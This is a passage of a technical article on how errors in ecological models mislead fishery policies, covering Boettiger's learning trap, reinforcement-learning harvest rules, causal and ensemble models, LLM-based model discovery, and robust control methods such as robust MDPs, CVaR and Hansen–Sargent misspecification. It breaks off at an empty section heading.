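The best policy in this fishery is constant escapement, with a target very close to the stock at which growth peaks. Model 1 is very wrong about how fast the fish grow but right about where growth peaks, so its policy leaves 800 tonnes in the water and yields 164 tonnes a year. Model 2's growth curve is much closer to the truth, but its policy leaves 500 tonnes and yields 63 tonnes a year, 62% less than Model 1's.

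Boettiger then let the manager learn from experience, starting with 99% confidence in Model 1. One observation reversed that confidence. With 800 tonnes left in the water, Model 1 forecasts 1,600 tonnes for next year and Model 2 forecasts 880, while the real fishery produces about 964. The manager therefore switched to Model 2 and began to overfish.

Boettiger puts the value of learning at −58% with two models, meaning that learning earned 58% less than Model 1 alone would have. With 42 models, the loss was 32%. The accompanying graph confirms that learning did harm, but not how much, because it plots stocks, quotas and beliefs but not earnings. The 2021 draft gives a larger loss for two models, 69%.

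### Why the manager cannot see the mistake

According to Boettiger, a manager who uses Model 2 gets little sign that anything is wrong. With the draft's numbers, the one clue would be that the stock is about 10% below the forecast nearly every year, because Model 2 predicts 125 tonnes of growth from a stock of 500 tonnes and the actual growth is 63 tonnes.

That clue disappears once the manager can re-estimate r and K. The model in the last column of the table predicts exactly the growth the manager sees at 500 tonnes, and its best policy is to keep the stock there. The manager concludes that the fishery is unproductive, and each year's count supports that conclusion, but overfishing is keeping it unproductive. The model is badly wrong about what would happen at 800 tonnes, but its policy never lets the stock reach that level. Comparing it with other models that use the same formula does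 not help, because with K at 1,000 tonnes they all put peak growth at 500.

According to the 2021 draft, the trap can occur only if some wrong models share the true model's best policy and the true model is missing from the candidates. Both conditions are common, but they do not always produce the trap. Boettiger says that constructed examples cannot show how often it occurs, though he expects it more often where systems are complex, managers observe only part of them, and few actions are available.

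The example shows that one feature of the growth curve, the position of its peak, determined the decision, and that overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether a model got that feature right. This is a reason to keep a plausible model that forecasts slightly worse than its rivals, but not a reason to prefer bad forecasters. Boettiger could pick out Model 1 because he knew the truth. A real manager with 42 models does not know which of the poor forecasters, if any, has its peak in the right place, and most of them probably do not.

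Forecast accuracy can mislead in real programmes too. *A niche for null models in adaptive resource management* examined the models that managers of mallard hunting weigh against each other. A null model with no mechanisms, in which the population simply persists, had forecast errors as small as those of the programme's top-weighted model, and its bias was more than six times smaller. But the null model doesn't include the effect of hunting, so managers couldn't use it to decide how many ducks hunters may shoot.

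### Simple models solved exactly, rich models solved roughly

Adding more of the ecosystem to a model makes the best policy much harder to compute. If a modeller divides each stock into 1,000 levels, a rule for one species needs 1,000 entries and a rule for three species needs a billion. For decades, economists therefore solved small models exactly, while ecologists built large models and tested only a few simple rules in them. Deep reinforcement learning can solve large models approximately.

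*Pretty darn good control* tested whether the rough solution is worth having. Its simplest model has one species, which grows by

rX(1 − X/K) − βHX²/(c² + X²)

where the second term is what a fixed number of predators, H, eat in a year. This fishery has a tipping point. If H rises past a threshold, the stock falls to a much lower level, and bringing H back to where it was does not restore it. The other three models have two competing prey species and a predator whose numbers also change. In each model, the team compared a neural network with constant escapement and a constant harvest rate over 100 simulated runs of up to 200 years. The reward was the weight of fish caught. A run ended early, with a penalty, if any species fell below 0.05 on a scale where unfished populations range from 0.5 to 1.

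| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| One species with a tipping point | The network rediscovered constant escapement; the constant harvest rate did considerably worse |
| Three species, one of them fished | All the rules did about equally well |
| Three species, both prey fished | The network did best, then the constant harvest rate, then constant escapement |
| The same, with one prey's growth rate halving over 100 years | Same order |

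The network's advantage in the last two models came mainly from protecting the predator. Most runs that ended early ended because the predator had nearly died out. When its numbers fell, the network cut fishing on both prey species, which left the predator more to eat. The classical rules could not do this because they respond only to the stock being fished. Lowering the constant harvest rate by 5% to 20% kept more runs from ending early, but it reduced the catch considerably.

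The escapement result is a reason to be cautious about exact solutions to simple models. Constant escapement is optimal or close to it for one species, but it came last when the fleet fished two species that shared a predator. However, the experiment compared simple rules with flexible ones, so it tests simple models against rich ones less directly than the paper's subtitle, "When are approximate solutions better than approximate models", suggests. The team tuned the classical rules in the same three-species simulator used to train the network, trying 51 × 51 combinations of settings. A manager with only a one-species model would have tuned them less well. The network also received error-free data on all three populations, which no real manager has.

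The team also tested stability by randomly changing every parameter of the fourth model by typical amounts of 4% to 20%. For each altered version, they trained a new network and retuned the escapement rule. The networks kept their advantage over constant escapement across 100 versions at each level, so the advantage did not depend on a particular choice of parameters. But because each network was tested on the version it was trained on, the test cannot show how a network would perform in a world different from the one it was trained in, which is what matters when the model has left something out.

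In the one-species model, the trained network fished hard at some very low stock sizes, where a sensible rule would stop fishing. Early in training, when the stock was often about to collapse, catching the last fish probably earned the most reward. Later the network kept the stock healthy, so it never returned to those sizes to learn otherwise. This barely affected its score in the simulator, but if an unmodelled disease or predator pushed a real stock down to those sizes, the policy would recommend heavy fishing when the stock could least withstand it.

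### When one more variable helps

A richer model also lets a policy observe more, which may or may not improve its decisions. *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* tested one additional observation, the average weight of a fish, in a simulated walleye fishery modelled on lakes in Alberta. The simulator tracks 20 age classes, and in one year out of 40, on average, the number of young fish is 10 to 30 times the usual level. A policy that observes only total weight cannot distinguish many small fish from a few large ones, so the team expected average weight to help whatever the goal.

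They tried three goals: the largest total catch, a steady catch (by giving less credit for each extra tonne in a good year), and a catch of trophy fish, in which only fish older than ten count. Here are the average scores over 500 simulated runs of 1,000 years. They are comparable only within a column:

| Rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant harvest rate | 237 | 401 | 96 |
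| Standard Canadian precautionary rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Precautionary rule, optimised | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Network that sees total weight | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Network that sees total and average weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

Using average weight raised the trophy score by about 30% over the next best rule but did not improve the total catch. With trophies as the goal, the network learned to stop fishing after a bumper generation hatched and to fish heavily 8 to 15 years later, when those fish were large. For the other goals, small fish count too, so there is less to gain from waiting. Whether a variable is critical therefore depends on the manager's goal as well as the biology, and a simulator detailed enough for one goal may leave out something critical for another.

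The steady-catch column shows that an extra variable can also lower the score. The second network could have ignored average weight and scored 402, but it scored 391. The team attributes the lower score to noise in the weight readings, which the network had learned to respond to strongly. They suggest that averaging the readings over several years and training a larger network for longer might fix the problem.

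### What each added part costs

Adding even a real mechanism can also make a model worse, because modelers have to estimate its strength. Suppose each degree of warming lowers r in the small fishery by 0.02, and the sea warms by two degrees. A model without temperature then overestimates r by 0.04 and the maximum sustainable yield by 10 tonnes. If the record is short, the estimated temperature effect might have a standard error of 0.03 per degree. A model that includes temperature would then typically be off by 0.06 in r, or 15 tonnes. Including temperature therefore makes the forecast worse until more data reduce the standard error below 0.02.

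Richer models can also lose their advantage when an ecosystem is changing. *Beyond single-species models* compared forecasts of a rodent community from a model that included interactions between species and a simpler one that didn't. The richer model forecast better in most tests, but slightly worse when the training data stopped just before a drought reorganised the community. One case is weak evidence, but the result makes sense because the richer model had learned relationships that the drought was about to change.

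Mistakes in a model's structure can distort catch limits. *The shadow model* examined models that map where sablefish live, which analysts also use to estimate how many there are. An incorrect structure, or a seemingly minor decision about which observations to keep, could lead analysts to overestimate the stock in many years and recommend catches that are too high. A policy trained on those estimates would inherit the error.

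A modeller should still consider temperature when the data cannot determine its effect. The modeller can leave it out of the main model and build a second model that includes it. A policy can then learn from both.

### Correlation and cause

A simulator has to predict what will happen when the manager does something new, and past data can mislead it even when all its past forecasts have been right. Suppose the small fishery's stock grows by 120 tonnes in a warm year and 60 in a cold one, and half of all years are warm. The manager has always known which kind of year was coming, and has allowed a catch of 110 tonnes in warm years and 50 in cold ones. The stock has therefore risen by 10 tonnes every year, whatever the catch. A model fitted only to the catches and stocks will predict the same rise every year, so an algorithm trained in that model will choose the larger catch, 110 tonnes, every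 year. Average growth is only 90 tonnes, so the stock will shrink by an average of 20 tonnes a year.

A causal model avoids this by representing which variables change which others. Here warmth affects growth, and through the manager's decisions it also affects the catch. Write z for the kind of year and a for the catch. The growth to expect after seeing a catch of a is

Σ E(growth | z) P(z | a)

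because a large catch is a sign of a warm year. When the manager sets the catch regardless of the weather, it no longer carries that information, and the growth to expect is

Σ E(growth | z) P(z)

For a catch of 110 tonnes, the first formula gives 120 tonnes of growth and the second gives 90. Only the second is useful for choosing a policy. A causal model also separates parts that can change independently, so if warm years become more common, the modeller can change P(z) and keep the rest.

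Both formulas require someone to have thought of temperature, but an experiment does not. If the manager tossed a coin each year to choose between catching 50 and 110 tonnes, growth would average about 90 tonnes after either catch, because large catches would no longer be linked to good years. This would be true even if nobody knew what made a year good. Random assignment is therefore the causal method that deals with causes nobody has listed. It is slow in a fishery, and its results apply only to the conditions during the experiment.

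Inferring causes from observation is hard even when no variables are hidden. Lubiana Botelho, Jeynes-Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Ecosystem Models Cannot Predict the Consequences of Conservation Management Decisions*, defend an earlier experiment on microcosms, small laboratory ecosystems in which researchers can count every species. They had fitted a standard model of interacting species to the counts and found thousands of parameter combinations that fitted about equally well. These combinations implied different effects between species, and the fitted models could not reliably predict how the ecosystem would respond to an intervention. Penalising complexity, adding stronger nonlinear effects and measuring fit differently did not help.

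Woodstock and Harris (2025), in *Ecosystem Models Can Predict the Consequences of Conservation Management Decisions*, object that the standard model is too crude to represent ecosystem models in general. For example, it doesn't account for predators getting full or prey hiding. They point to models of intermediate complexity, which include only the species that matter most for a particular decision. Independent experts have reviewed and accepted some ecosystem models for use, including one that helps set fishing limits for forage fish off the US Atlantic coast.

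Lubiana Botelho and colleagues concede that one study cannot show how widespread the failure is, and that their model may have had the wrong structure. The result is no less worrying for anyone training a policy, because the model's good fit gave no warning that its structure might be wrong. Expert review is valuable, but passing it is weaker evidence for a model than correctly predicting the result of a management action. Both sides agree that modellers should check their models against data much more rigorously.

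### Building models that differ in structure

When several models fit the data, a modeller can train a policy on all of them. Modellers call such a collection an ensemble. Its value depends on how the members differ. Boettiger's 42 models all used the same formula, rX(1 − X/K), in which growth always peaks at half of K. Adding one number, m, gives

rXᵐ(1 − X/K)

in which growth peaks at K × m/(m + 1). With m at 1 this is the old formula, and with m at 4 it is the true one. Suppose that the manager knows K is 1,000 tonnes and has seen the stock grow by 63 tonnes from 500, and nothing else. For every m there is an r that fits both facts:

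| m | Growth at 500 tonnes | Best stock to leave | Predicted yearly catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 500 | 63 |
| 2 | 63 | 667 | 74 |
| 4 | 63 | 800 | 164 |

The manager cannot use the data to choose between these three models, but now knows that the best stock might be well above 500 tonnes and that it could be worth finding out whether it is. This possibility was an unknown unknown and is now a known unknown. The 42 models that differed only in r and K could not have revealed it.

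Deciding which structures to include in a model requires knowledge of the ecosystem. Balstad, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *Eight quick tips for data-model integration in ecology*, advise modellers to combine measurements with expert opinion and local knowledge, and to use several models with different assumptions. They describe a model of Pacific herring that drew on Indigenous knowledge of migration. It included an underappreciated mechanism, in which herring follow leaders, so the team could study what this behaviour meant for fishery management. In another case, data seemed to show that lake animals could survive with almost no oxygen. After talking to others and reading further, the modellers realised that the readings came from stagnant water at the bottom, whereas their model assumed a well-mixed lake.

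When there are too few data to fit even one model, modellers can generate an ensemble from general expectations about ecosystems. *Unlocking ensemble ecosystem modelling for large and complex networks* describes a method that keeps only parameter sets that let all the species coexist and make the ecosystem stable. Managers can then test plans on the resulting models. But the filter also removes any model of an ecosystem that is already losing a species, which a cautious manager would want to include. The models also share the same equations, so anything those equations leave out is missing from every model.

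Even very different kinds of models can share an error. Storch, Glaser and colleagues compared single-species fishery models with models of whole marine ecosystems in *Stock assessment and end-to-end ecosystem models alter dynamics of fisheries data* (2017). They warn that the output of both kinds may vary less than the real populations do, making those populations look more stable than they are. A policy trained on both could still perform poorly when populations swing widely.

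The effect of shared errors is easy to calculate. If n models each have a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If ten models each have a typical error of 10 tonnes and their errors are independent, their average has a typical error of only 3.2 tonnes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average's typical error is 7.4 tonnes, and averaging a thousand such models would only reduce it to 7.1. A mechanism that every model omits causes a shared error of this kind, so adding more models that omit it hardly helps.

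### AI systems that propose missing mechanisms

Large language models are trained on far more ecology than any modelling team has read, so they can suggest model structures that the team has not considered. Since 2025, researchers have built several systems that use them this way. Typically, the language model writes equations or programs, a numerical routine fits them to data, and the system feeds the results back to guide the next round.

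*Data-Driven Discovery of Mechanistic Ecosystem Models with LLMs* applies this to ecosystems with a system called AIME, which combines language models with evolutionary search. On a model of nutrients, plankton and the animals that eat plankton, AIME's best attempts recovered the known dynamics almost perfectly. This shows that AIME can assemble a working model from data. It is weaker evidence that AIME can find missing mechanisms, because such models are standard in ecology and the language model had probably seen many of them. The second test was a model of crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral.

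*LLM-ODE* (2026) describes a similar system for finding equations that govern how things change over time. Older methods alter candidate equations at random, whereas this one has a language model suggest the changes. It found a wider variety of good candidates in fewer steps and performed better as the number of variables grew. One established method failed with four variables, which is a small number for an ecosystem model. With more variables, though, the equations LLM-ODE found still differed from the true ones.

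It is also unclear how often such systems find something new. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) treats the search as Bayesian inference over possible programs and identifies the language model's ability to propose relevant structures as the bottleneck. It argues that whether new mechanisms emerge depends on the application, the data and the modelling assumptions. Better language models should propose relevant structures more often. For now, these systems seem best suited to finding omissions that someone has already written about. That would still be useful, since suggesting a mating threshold or a change in a predator's diet would spare some managers a surprise, even if biologists already knew of both ideas.

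Language models can also help to build larger models, though they handle some steps better than others. *AI-Driven Knowledge Synthesis for Food Web Parameterisation* tested a system that sorts species into groups and works out which groups eat which, for four regions of Australia. When the team repeated the process, the groupings matched more than 99.7% of the time, but the feeding links were only moderately consistent. The links matter more for policy, because they determine what happens to one species when fishing removes another. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a system can make the same mistake every time.

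Generating ideas now takes little effort compared with testing them. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), an article on machine learning in physics, warns that a system that can propose a hundred things a model might be missing can also produce a hundred plausible explanations for any anomaly, and that people still have to work out which ones are interesting. If all 100 explanations are wrong and each has a 5% chance of passing a statistical test by luck, about five will pass. Short ecological records make these false explanations difficult to rule out.

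*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) addresses the testing problem. A fixed set of candidates can never recover a kind of model that is missing from it, so the paper's system uses a language model to propose new kinds. A numerical engine fits the models and averages their predictions, weighting each by how well the data support it. To separate models that fit equally well, the system chooses an experiment for which they predict different results. In chemistry, the experiment might be to add a large amount of one molecule and measure how fast the reaction goes.

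For a fishery, the first half of this method would be risky without the second. Weighing models by how well past data support them led Boettiger's manager away from Model 1. A language model that proposed 1,000 more formulas would not prevent this if the data all came from a stock of 500 tonnes, because the three models in the last table would still fit equally well. An experiment that let the stock grow towards 800 tonnes would tell them apart, since they predict yearly growth of 40, 64 and 164 tonnes at that size, but the fleet would have to give up some catch for several years.

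## Training a policy to withstand errors in its model

Experiments to tell the models apart take years, and the fleet needs a quota this year. A manager who doesn't yet know which model is right can look for a policy that does acceptably under all of them. Robust methods start from the best-guess model, called the nominal model, and build an uncertainty set around it, which contains the models the policy must withstand. They score each policy by its result under the model in the set where it does worst.

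Take the small fishery with a nominal r of 0.4, and suppose the manager fears that r may be lower. Under a constant harvest rate h, the yield hK(1 − h/r) falls whenever r falls. The worst model is therefore the one with the lowest r, and the best rate against it is half that r. The lower the manager lets r go, the more the protection costs (yields are in tonnes a year):

| Lowest r in the set | Robust harvest rate | Its yield at the lowest r | Yield of the usual 20% rate at the lowest r | Robust rate's yield if r is really 0.4 |
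|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 15% | 75 | 67 | 94 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 50 | 0 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 25 | 0 | 44 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Allowing for an r of 0.3 lowers the catch by only 6 tonnes a year if r is not that low, and raises it by 8 if it is. Allowing for 0.2 lowers the catch by 25 tonnes a year, but the usual harvest would wipe out the stock at that growth rate. In the last row, the set includes a stock that never grows, so the robust policy closes the fishery permanently.

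Dietterich warned about that last row. He treated the worst case as an adversary's choice, and an adversary with no limits can create conditions so bad that the policy that copes best with them is useless in all others. He proposed giving the adversary a budget, which caps the total size of the errors, and solving the problem for several budgets so that the manager can see how much performance must be given up for each increase in protection. Choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret instead of the highest worst-case yield is another way to avoid such extremes.

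### Planning against the worst case year by year

A constant harvest rate has only one number to choose. To find a policy that responds to the state of the system, researchers use a robust Markov decision process. It keeps the states, actions and rewards of the ordinary kind but replaces the transition probabilities P with a set U of possible ones. The best policy is the one that achieves

max over π of min over P in U of E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

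An ordinary Markov decision process can be solved with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the states that may follow:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The robust version takes the worst average that the set allows:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ min Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where the minimum runs over every P in U(s, a), the set for that state and action. An algorithm starts from any guess at V and applies the right-hand side again and again. Averages, minimums and maximums cannot widen the gap between two sets of values, and the factor γ shrinks it. When γ is below 1, every pass therefore brings the guess closer to a single answer.

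For example, a healthy fish stock can be fished heavily, landing 100 tonnes a year with a 2% chance of a crash each year, or lightly, landing 75 tonnes a year with a 0.5% chance. After a crash there are no more catches. With γ at 0.95, heavy fishing is worth 100/(1 − 0.95 × 0.98), or 1,449 tonnes of discounted catch. Light fishing is worth 1,370, so the ordinary method selects heavy fishing.

Now suppose the crash chances may be wrong. A common way to limit the error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far an alternative distribution Q departs from the nominal P:

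D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(s′) ln[ Q(s′) / P(s′) ]

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) builds its uncertainty set this way, including every Q whose divergence is at most a chosen radius. With a radius of 0.05, the chance of a crash under heavy fishing can rise from 2% to about 7.8%, because 0.078 × ln(0.078/0.02) + 0.922 × ln(0.922/0.98) ≈ 0.05.

| | Heavy fishing | Light fishing |
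|---|---|---|
| Nominal chance of a crash each year | 2% | 0.5% |
| Discounted catch under the nominal model | 1,449 tonnes | 1,370 tonnes |
| Worst chance of a crash within the radius | 7.8% | 4.1% |
| Discounted catch in the worst case | 806 tonnes | 847 tonnes |

The robust method chooses light fishing. In the worst case, light fishing's chance of a crash grows by a larger factor, but heavy fishing is still more likely to cause a crash, and its larger catch no longer makes up for that risk.

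The minimum can go inside the equation only if the set is "rectangular", which means that the error for one state and action doesn't restrict the error for any other. This makes the problem easier to solve, but it also allows models that make no sense. For example, every version of the growth formula with the exponent m fits growth of 63 tonnes at a stock of 500. When m is 1, the stock grows by 47 tonnes a year at a size of 250 and by 40 at 800. When m is 4, it grows by 6 and 164. A rectangular set built from these two models lets the adversary combine the 6 with the 40, producing a stock that grows slowly at both sizes, which neither model predicts.

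A set that links the errors in different states would exclude that fish. Pérez (2026) explains in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* that such sets give less pessimistic answers but make the problem harder to solve. Pérez proves that a standard algorithm solves the fully rectangular problem in polynomial time when the set has linear boundaries and the discount factor is fixed. If the errors under different actions in the same state depend on each other, the best policy may have to choose its actions partly at random.

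### Unlucky runs and wrong odds

Another cautious approach is to keep a single model and focus on its worst runs. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean result over the worst share α of outcomes. It equals the ordinary average when α is 100% and approaches the worst outcome as α approaches zero. Dietterich thought it suited endangered species, since a plan can have a good average even if the species goes extinct in a quarter of the runs. In his example, with α at 10%, the worst tenth of outcomes averaged 3.06 under an ordinary policy. A policy chosen to maximise CVaR raised that to 3.94 but lost a significant part of the best outcomes.

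Optimizing CVaR protects against errors in the model as well as bad luck within a correct one, as Chow, Tamar and colleagues proved in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015). A policy's CVaR at level α equals its average result after an adversary has changed the transition probabilities to do the most harm possible without making any sequence of future states more than 1/α times as likely as before.

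Guarding against bad luck and guarding against wrong probabilities can amount to the same calculation. Suppose a policy is simulated in ten equally likely futures and lands 3,000 tonnes in eight of them, 1,300 in one and 900 in one. The mean of the worst 20% is 1,100 tonnes. Now suppose an adversary can multiply each future's probability by up to five. To lower the average as far as possible, the adversary raises the probability of the two worst futures from 10% to 50% each, which leaves zero for the other eight. The average over all ten futures is then also 1,100 tonnes.

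The cap applies to the whole path, so the adversary has to divide its distortions among the years. With α at 10%, it can make one bad year ten times as likely, or each of two bad years about three times as likely, but it cannot make every bad year ten times as likely. A rectangular set has no such limit, so an annual error that looks modest can add up to a very pessimistic view of a long plan. For example, raising the chance of a crash from 2% to 7.8% in every year raises the chance of a crash within 30 years from 45% to 91%.

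Finding the policy with the best CVaR is harder than it first seemed. Chow and colleagues also proposed an algorithm that tracks the remaining level of risk as an extra state, and many later papers adopted it. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. The algorithm picks the best action separately for each way the adversary might divide its budget among the states, but a real policy's actions must be fixed before the division is known. The algorithm can therefore return a poor policy and calculate a value that no policy could achieve, however finely the risk levels are divided. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) adds a case in which no single policy can be best for three different starting levels of risk, because it would have to take three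 different actions in the same state at the same level of risk.

The link between CVaR and wrong odds still holds. The same decomposition evaluates a fixed policy correctly, and Hau and colleagues note that older algorithms, which track the reward accumulated so far, are unaffected. In a fishery, a policy from such an algorithm must use the total catch to date as well as the size of the stock.

### Robust control in economics

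Governments choose taxes and interest rates with models that they know to be simplifications. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent have adapted robust control to such decisions. Engineers developed the method for machines that do not behave exactly as their equations predict. Hansen and Sargent's book chapter *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* separates three things that people tend to lump together as uncertainty. Risk is not knowing the outcome when the probabilities are known, as when half of all years are warm and nobody can say whether the next one will be. Ambiguity is not knowing how much weight to give each of several models, such as one with an r of 0.3 and one with an r of 0.5. Misspecification means that a model's probabilities are wrong in ways the manager does not know, as they would be if an unsuspected predator had moved in.

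For ambiguity, they start from baseline weights π(θ) on the models and let an adversary multiply each weight by a factor n(θ). The adversary pays a price ξ for each unit of KL divergence between the new weights and the old ones. If U(θ) is what a policy achieves under model θ, the most harmful factors are proportional to

exp( −U(θ)/ξ )

and the value of the policy, after allowing for the adversary, is

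−ξ ln Σ π(θ) exp( −U(θ)/ξ )

The adversary thus shifts weight towards the models under which the policy does badly, and shifts more when ξ is low. In the small fishery, a fixed quota of 100 tonnes yields 3,000 tonnes over 30 years without the predator and 1,277 with it, while a quota of 70 yields 2,100 either way. If the baseline weight on the predator is 20%, the higher quota yields 2,655 tonnes on average. With ξ at 1,000 its adjusted value is 2,348 tonnes, which still beats the lower quota, but with ξ at 500 it is 2,022, and the manager should switch to the lower quota.

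In that last calculation, the adversary raised the weight on the predator from 20% to 89%. Hansen and Sargent do not regard such a number as a belief, but they do think it deserves serious inspection. A manager who finds 89% absurd can conclude that ξ is too low. The weight also shows what the caution is meant to guard against, which is a practical advantage over simply cutting the quota by some percentage.

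Their treatment of misspecification comes closest to addressing unknown unknowns. In *Why policymakers need to form decisions around what they don't know*, Hansen describes it as surrounding each model with a vast number of others whose form is unknown and which fit the data nearly as well. Nobody has to write these models down. The adversary can change the odds of any outcome the model allows, whatever the cause, so a policy can gain some protection from a predator or disease that no one has imagined.

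The size of the cloud can be judged by how much data it would take to detect an error that large. If the true distribution lies at a KL divergence of 0.05 from the nominal one in every year, each year of data adds 0.05, on average, to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the truth. After 40 years, those odds have typically grown by a factor of e², or about seven. A manager with 40 years of surveys could easily miss an error of that size, so guarding against one is reasonable.

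*Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023), an earlier journal article by the same two economists, distinguishes a decision-maker who trusts all the listed models but is unsure how to weight them from one who accepts the weights but distrusts the models. The two need different protection, because choosing the weights carefully cannot correct for a mechanism that every model leaves out.

Hansen argues that, in many examples from macroeconomics, taking so many doubts seriously leads to policies that depend less on the details of any one model, not to the paralysis that critics often predict. The small fishery supports this, since a constant harvest rate copes with the predator that wipes out the stock under a fixed quota. A manager who allowed for that error could change the form of the rule and keep fishing. The adversary's choice can also vary with conditions. In one of Hansen's examples,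 investors fear during a boom that growth will end and during a slump that stagnation will continue, so no single pessimistic forecast would represent their doubts.

### Training in many simulators at once

Solving for an exact worst case is seldom practical when the policy is a neural network and the simulator has thousands of parts. Researchers usually vary the simulator instead, drawing new values for growth rates, costs or the timing of storms at the start of each training run, so the network must work under varied conditions. This method is called domain randomisation. CAPTAIN was trained this way, with artificial species and costs that changed from run to run.

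Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) point out in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that such training still optimises for the average case. Suppose five simulators of the small fishery have r at 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, and training uses them equally. A constant harvest rate of 19% gives the best average yield, while 15% gives the best worst-case yield. Under the harshest simulator, harvesting at 19% yields 69 tonnes a year and harvesting at 15% yields 75.

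Kim and Sreenath shift the training towards the worst case by using a simulator more often when the current policy does badly in it. They weight the simulators with the same exponential formula as Hansen and Sargent. If each extra tonne of yield cuts a simulator's weight by about 5%, the harshest of the five accounts for 55% of the training instead of 20%, and retraining with these weights lowers the harvest rate to about 17%. A limit on the KL divergence keeps the program from training on the harshest simulator alone. They also warn that the worst case may lie between the simulators in the collection, so they add a second network that makes bad outcomes count for more within each run.

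A policy with memory can sacrifice less catch for the sake of caution by inferring which simulator it is in. At a stock of 500 tonnes, the fish add 75 tonnes in a year if r is 0.3 and 125 tonnes if it is 0.5. Suppose chance moves growth up or down by 20 tonnes in a typical year. If the two values start out equally likely and growth is then 75 tonnes, the odds become about 23 to 1 in favour of the lower r. A policy that retains this information can settle on a harvest rate of 15% if r is 0.3 and 25% if it is 0.5, landing 75 or 125 tonnes a year. A fixed rate of 15% lands 75 or 105. Designers don't have to program this inference, because a network that can store information from earlier steps will learn to make it if doing so raises the reward across the varied simulators.

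CVaR can also make this kind of policy more cautious. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) treats the manager's beliefs about the models as part of the problem. It proves that maximising CVaR in this setting guards against an adversary who can change both the initial odds on the models and the transitions within them, with the combined effect capped at a factor of 1/α. If α is 10%, for example, the adversary could raise the initial chance of a predator from 5% to 50%, but could not then also make the years with the predator worse.

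A policy with memory will respond to a world unlike any of its simulators as if it were the most similar world it was trained on. That can be good enough. A predator that eats a quarter of each year's growth looks just like an r of 0.3, and the right response is the same. But if the stock has a mating threshold at 200 tonnes, nothing unusual happens above it, and the policy will put more and more weight on an r of 0.4. If a bad year then pushes the stock below the threshold, the policy will respond as if growth were slow and keep fishing at a reduced rate, when even a closed season would no longer be enough for the stock to recover.

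### What the model rules out

None of the methods so far that reweight probabilities can account for an event to which the nominal model gives zero probability. In the heavy fishing example, a KL radius of 0.05 raised the worst-case chance of a crash from 2% to 7.8%. If the nominal model had no mechanism for a crash, its chance of one would be zero. Any alternative model with a positive chance q would then contribute q × ln(q/0) to the divergence, which is infinite. No finite radius would include that alternative, so the worst-case chance of a crash would stay at zero.

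Hau and colleagues include this condition in their definition of a related risk measure, requiring that an outcome with zero probability under the nominal model keep zero probability. The adversary in CVaR multiplies probabilities, and zero times 1/α is zero. Hansen and Sargent's adversary multiplies the weights on models, so a model with no weight never gains any. In the two-action fishery, if the modeller overlooked crashes, heavy fishing is worth 2,000 tonnes and light fishing 1,500 at every radius, so the robust and ordinary policies both choose heavy fishing.

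Robust training can make matters worse when a model includes some dangers and omits others. Suppose a fleet can work a well-studied ground, which yields 75 tonnes a year with a 0.5% chance of a crash, or an unstudied one, which yields 60 tonnes and has no recorded crashes. Their nominal values are 1,370 and 1,200 tonnes. With a radius of 0.05, the value of the well-studied ground falls to 847 tonnes while that of the unstudied one stays at 1,200, so the robust policy sends the fleet to the ground the manager knows least about. Caution towards unfamiliar situations would instead favour the well-studied ground.

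One way to account for a crash that the nominal model gives zero probability is to assign it a tiny probability from the start. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, a radius of 0.05 allows a worst case of 1.3%, so even a tiny probability has a large effect. Another way is to measure the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the alternative to the nominal model. A radius of 0.05 then lets the probability of a crash rise from zero to 4.9%.

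Wasserstein distance is a more natural choice for quantities like a fish stock. It measures how much probability has to move and how far, in the units of the state. Suppose the nominal model predicts a stock of exactly 500 tonnes next year. A KL set around it contains only that prediction. A Wasserstein set with a radius of 5 tonnes also includes a stock of exactly 495 tonnes. It even includes a 1% chance that the stock falls to zero, because moving 1% of the probability by 500 tonnes gives a distance of 5 tonnes. Herremans and colleagues use a generalisation of this distance partly because it can include outcomes that have zero probability under the nominal model.

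Measuring distance in tonnes also makes small stocks look more fragile than large ones, without anybody having to specify what might harm them. If the prediction is 200 tonnes instead of 500, the same radius allows a 2.5% chance of losing everything. A bare reserve of probability for "something else" cannot supply this useful biological information. The information is only as good as the measure of distance, though, and a forest or an economy has no single obvious measure.

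Whichever distance is used, every member of the uncertainty set is, by Pérez's definition, an ordinary Markov decision process with the same states as the nominal one, so next year's odds depend only on this year's stock and catch. A hidden variable breaks that assumption. If a predator population builds up unseen, the odds for a stock of 500 tonnes will differ between the first year and the tenth, and no single member of the set can represent both.

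The guarantee can still hold in this case if the true odds stay inside the set after every possible history, because a rectangular set already allows for the worst odds in every year. Suppose the predators eat 5 tonnes in the first year, and then 5 tonnes more each year than the year before. A Wasserstein radius of 20 tonnes covers the loss for four years, but from the fifth year the true odds are outside the set. To cover ten years, the manager would need a radius of 50 tonnes from the beginning, and so would be planning in the first year for a loss nine years away. A policy that also depended on the predators could allow normal fishing at first and reduce it later, but it would need the missing variable, or at least some sign of it.

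### What recent experiments tested

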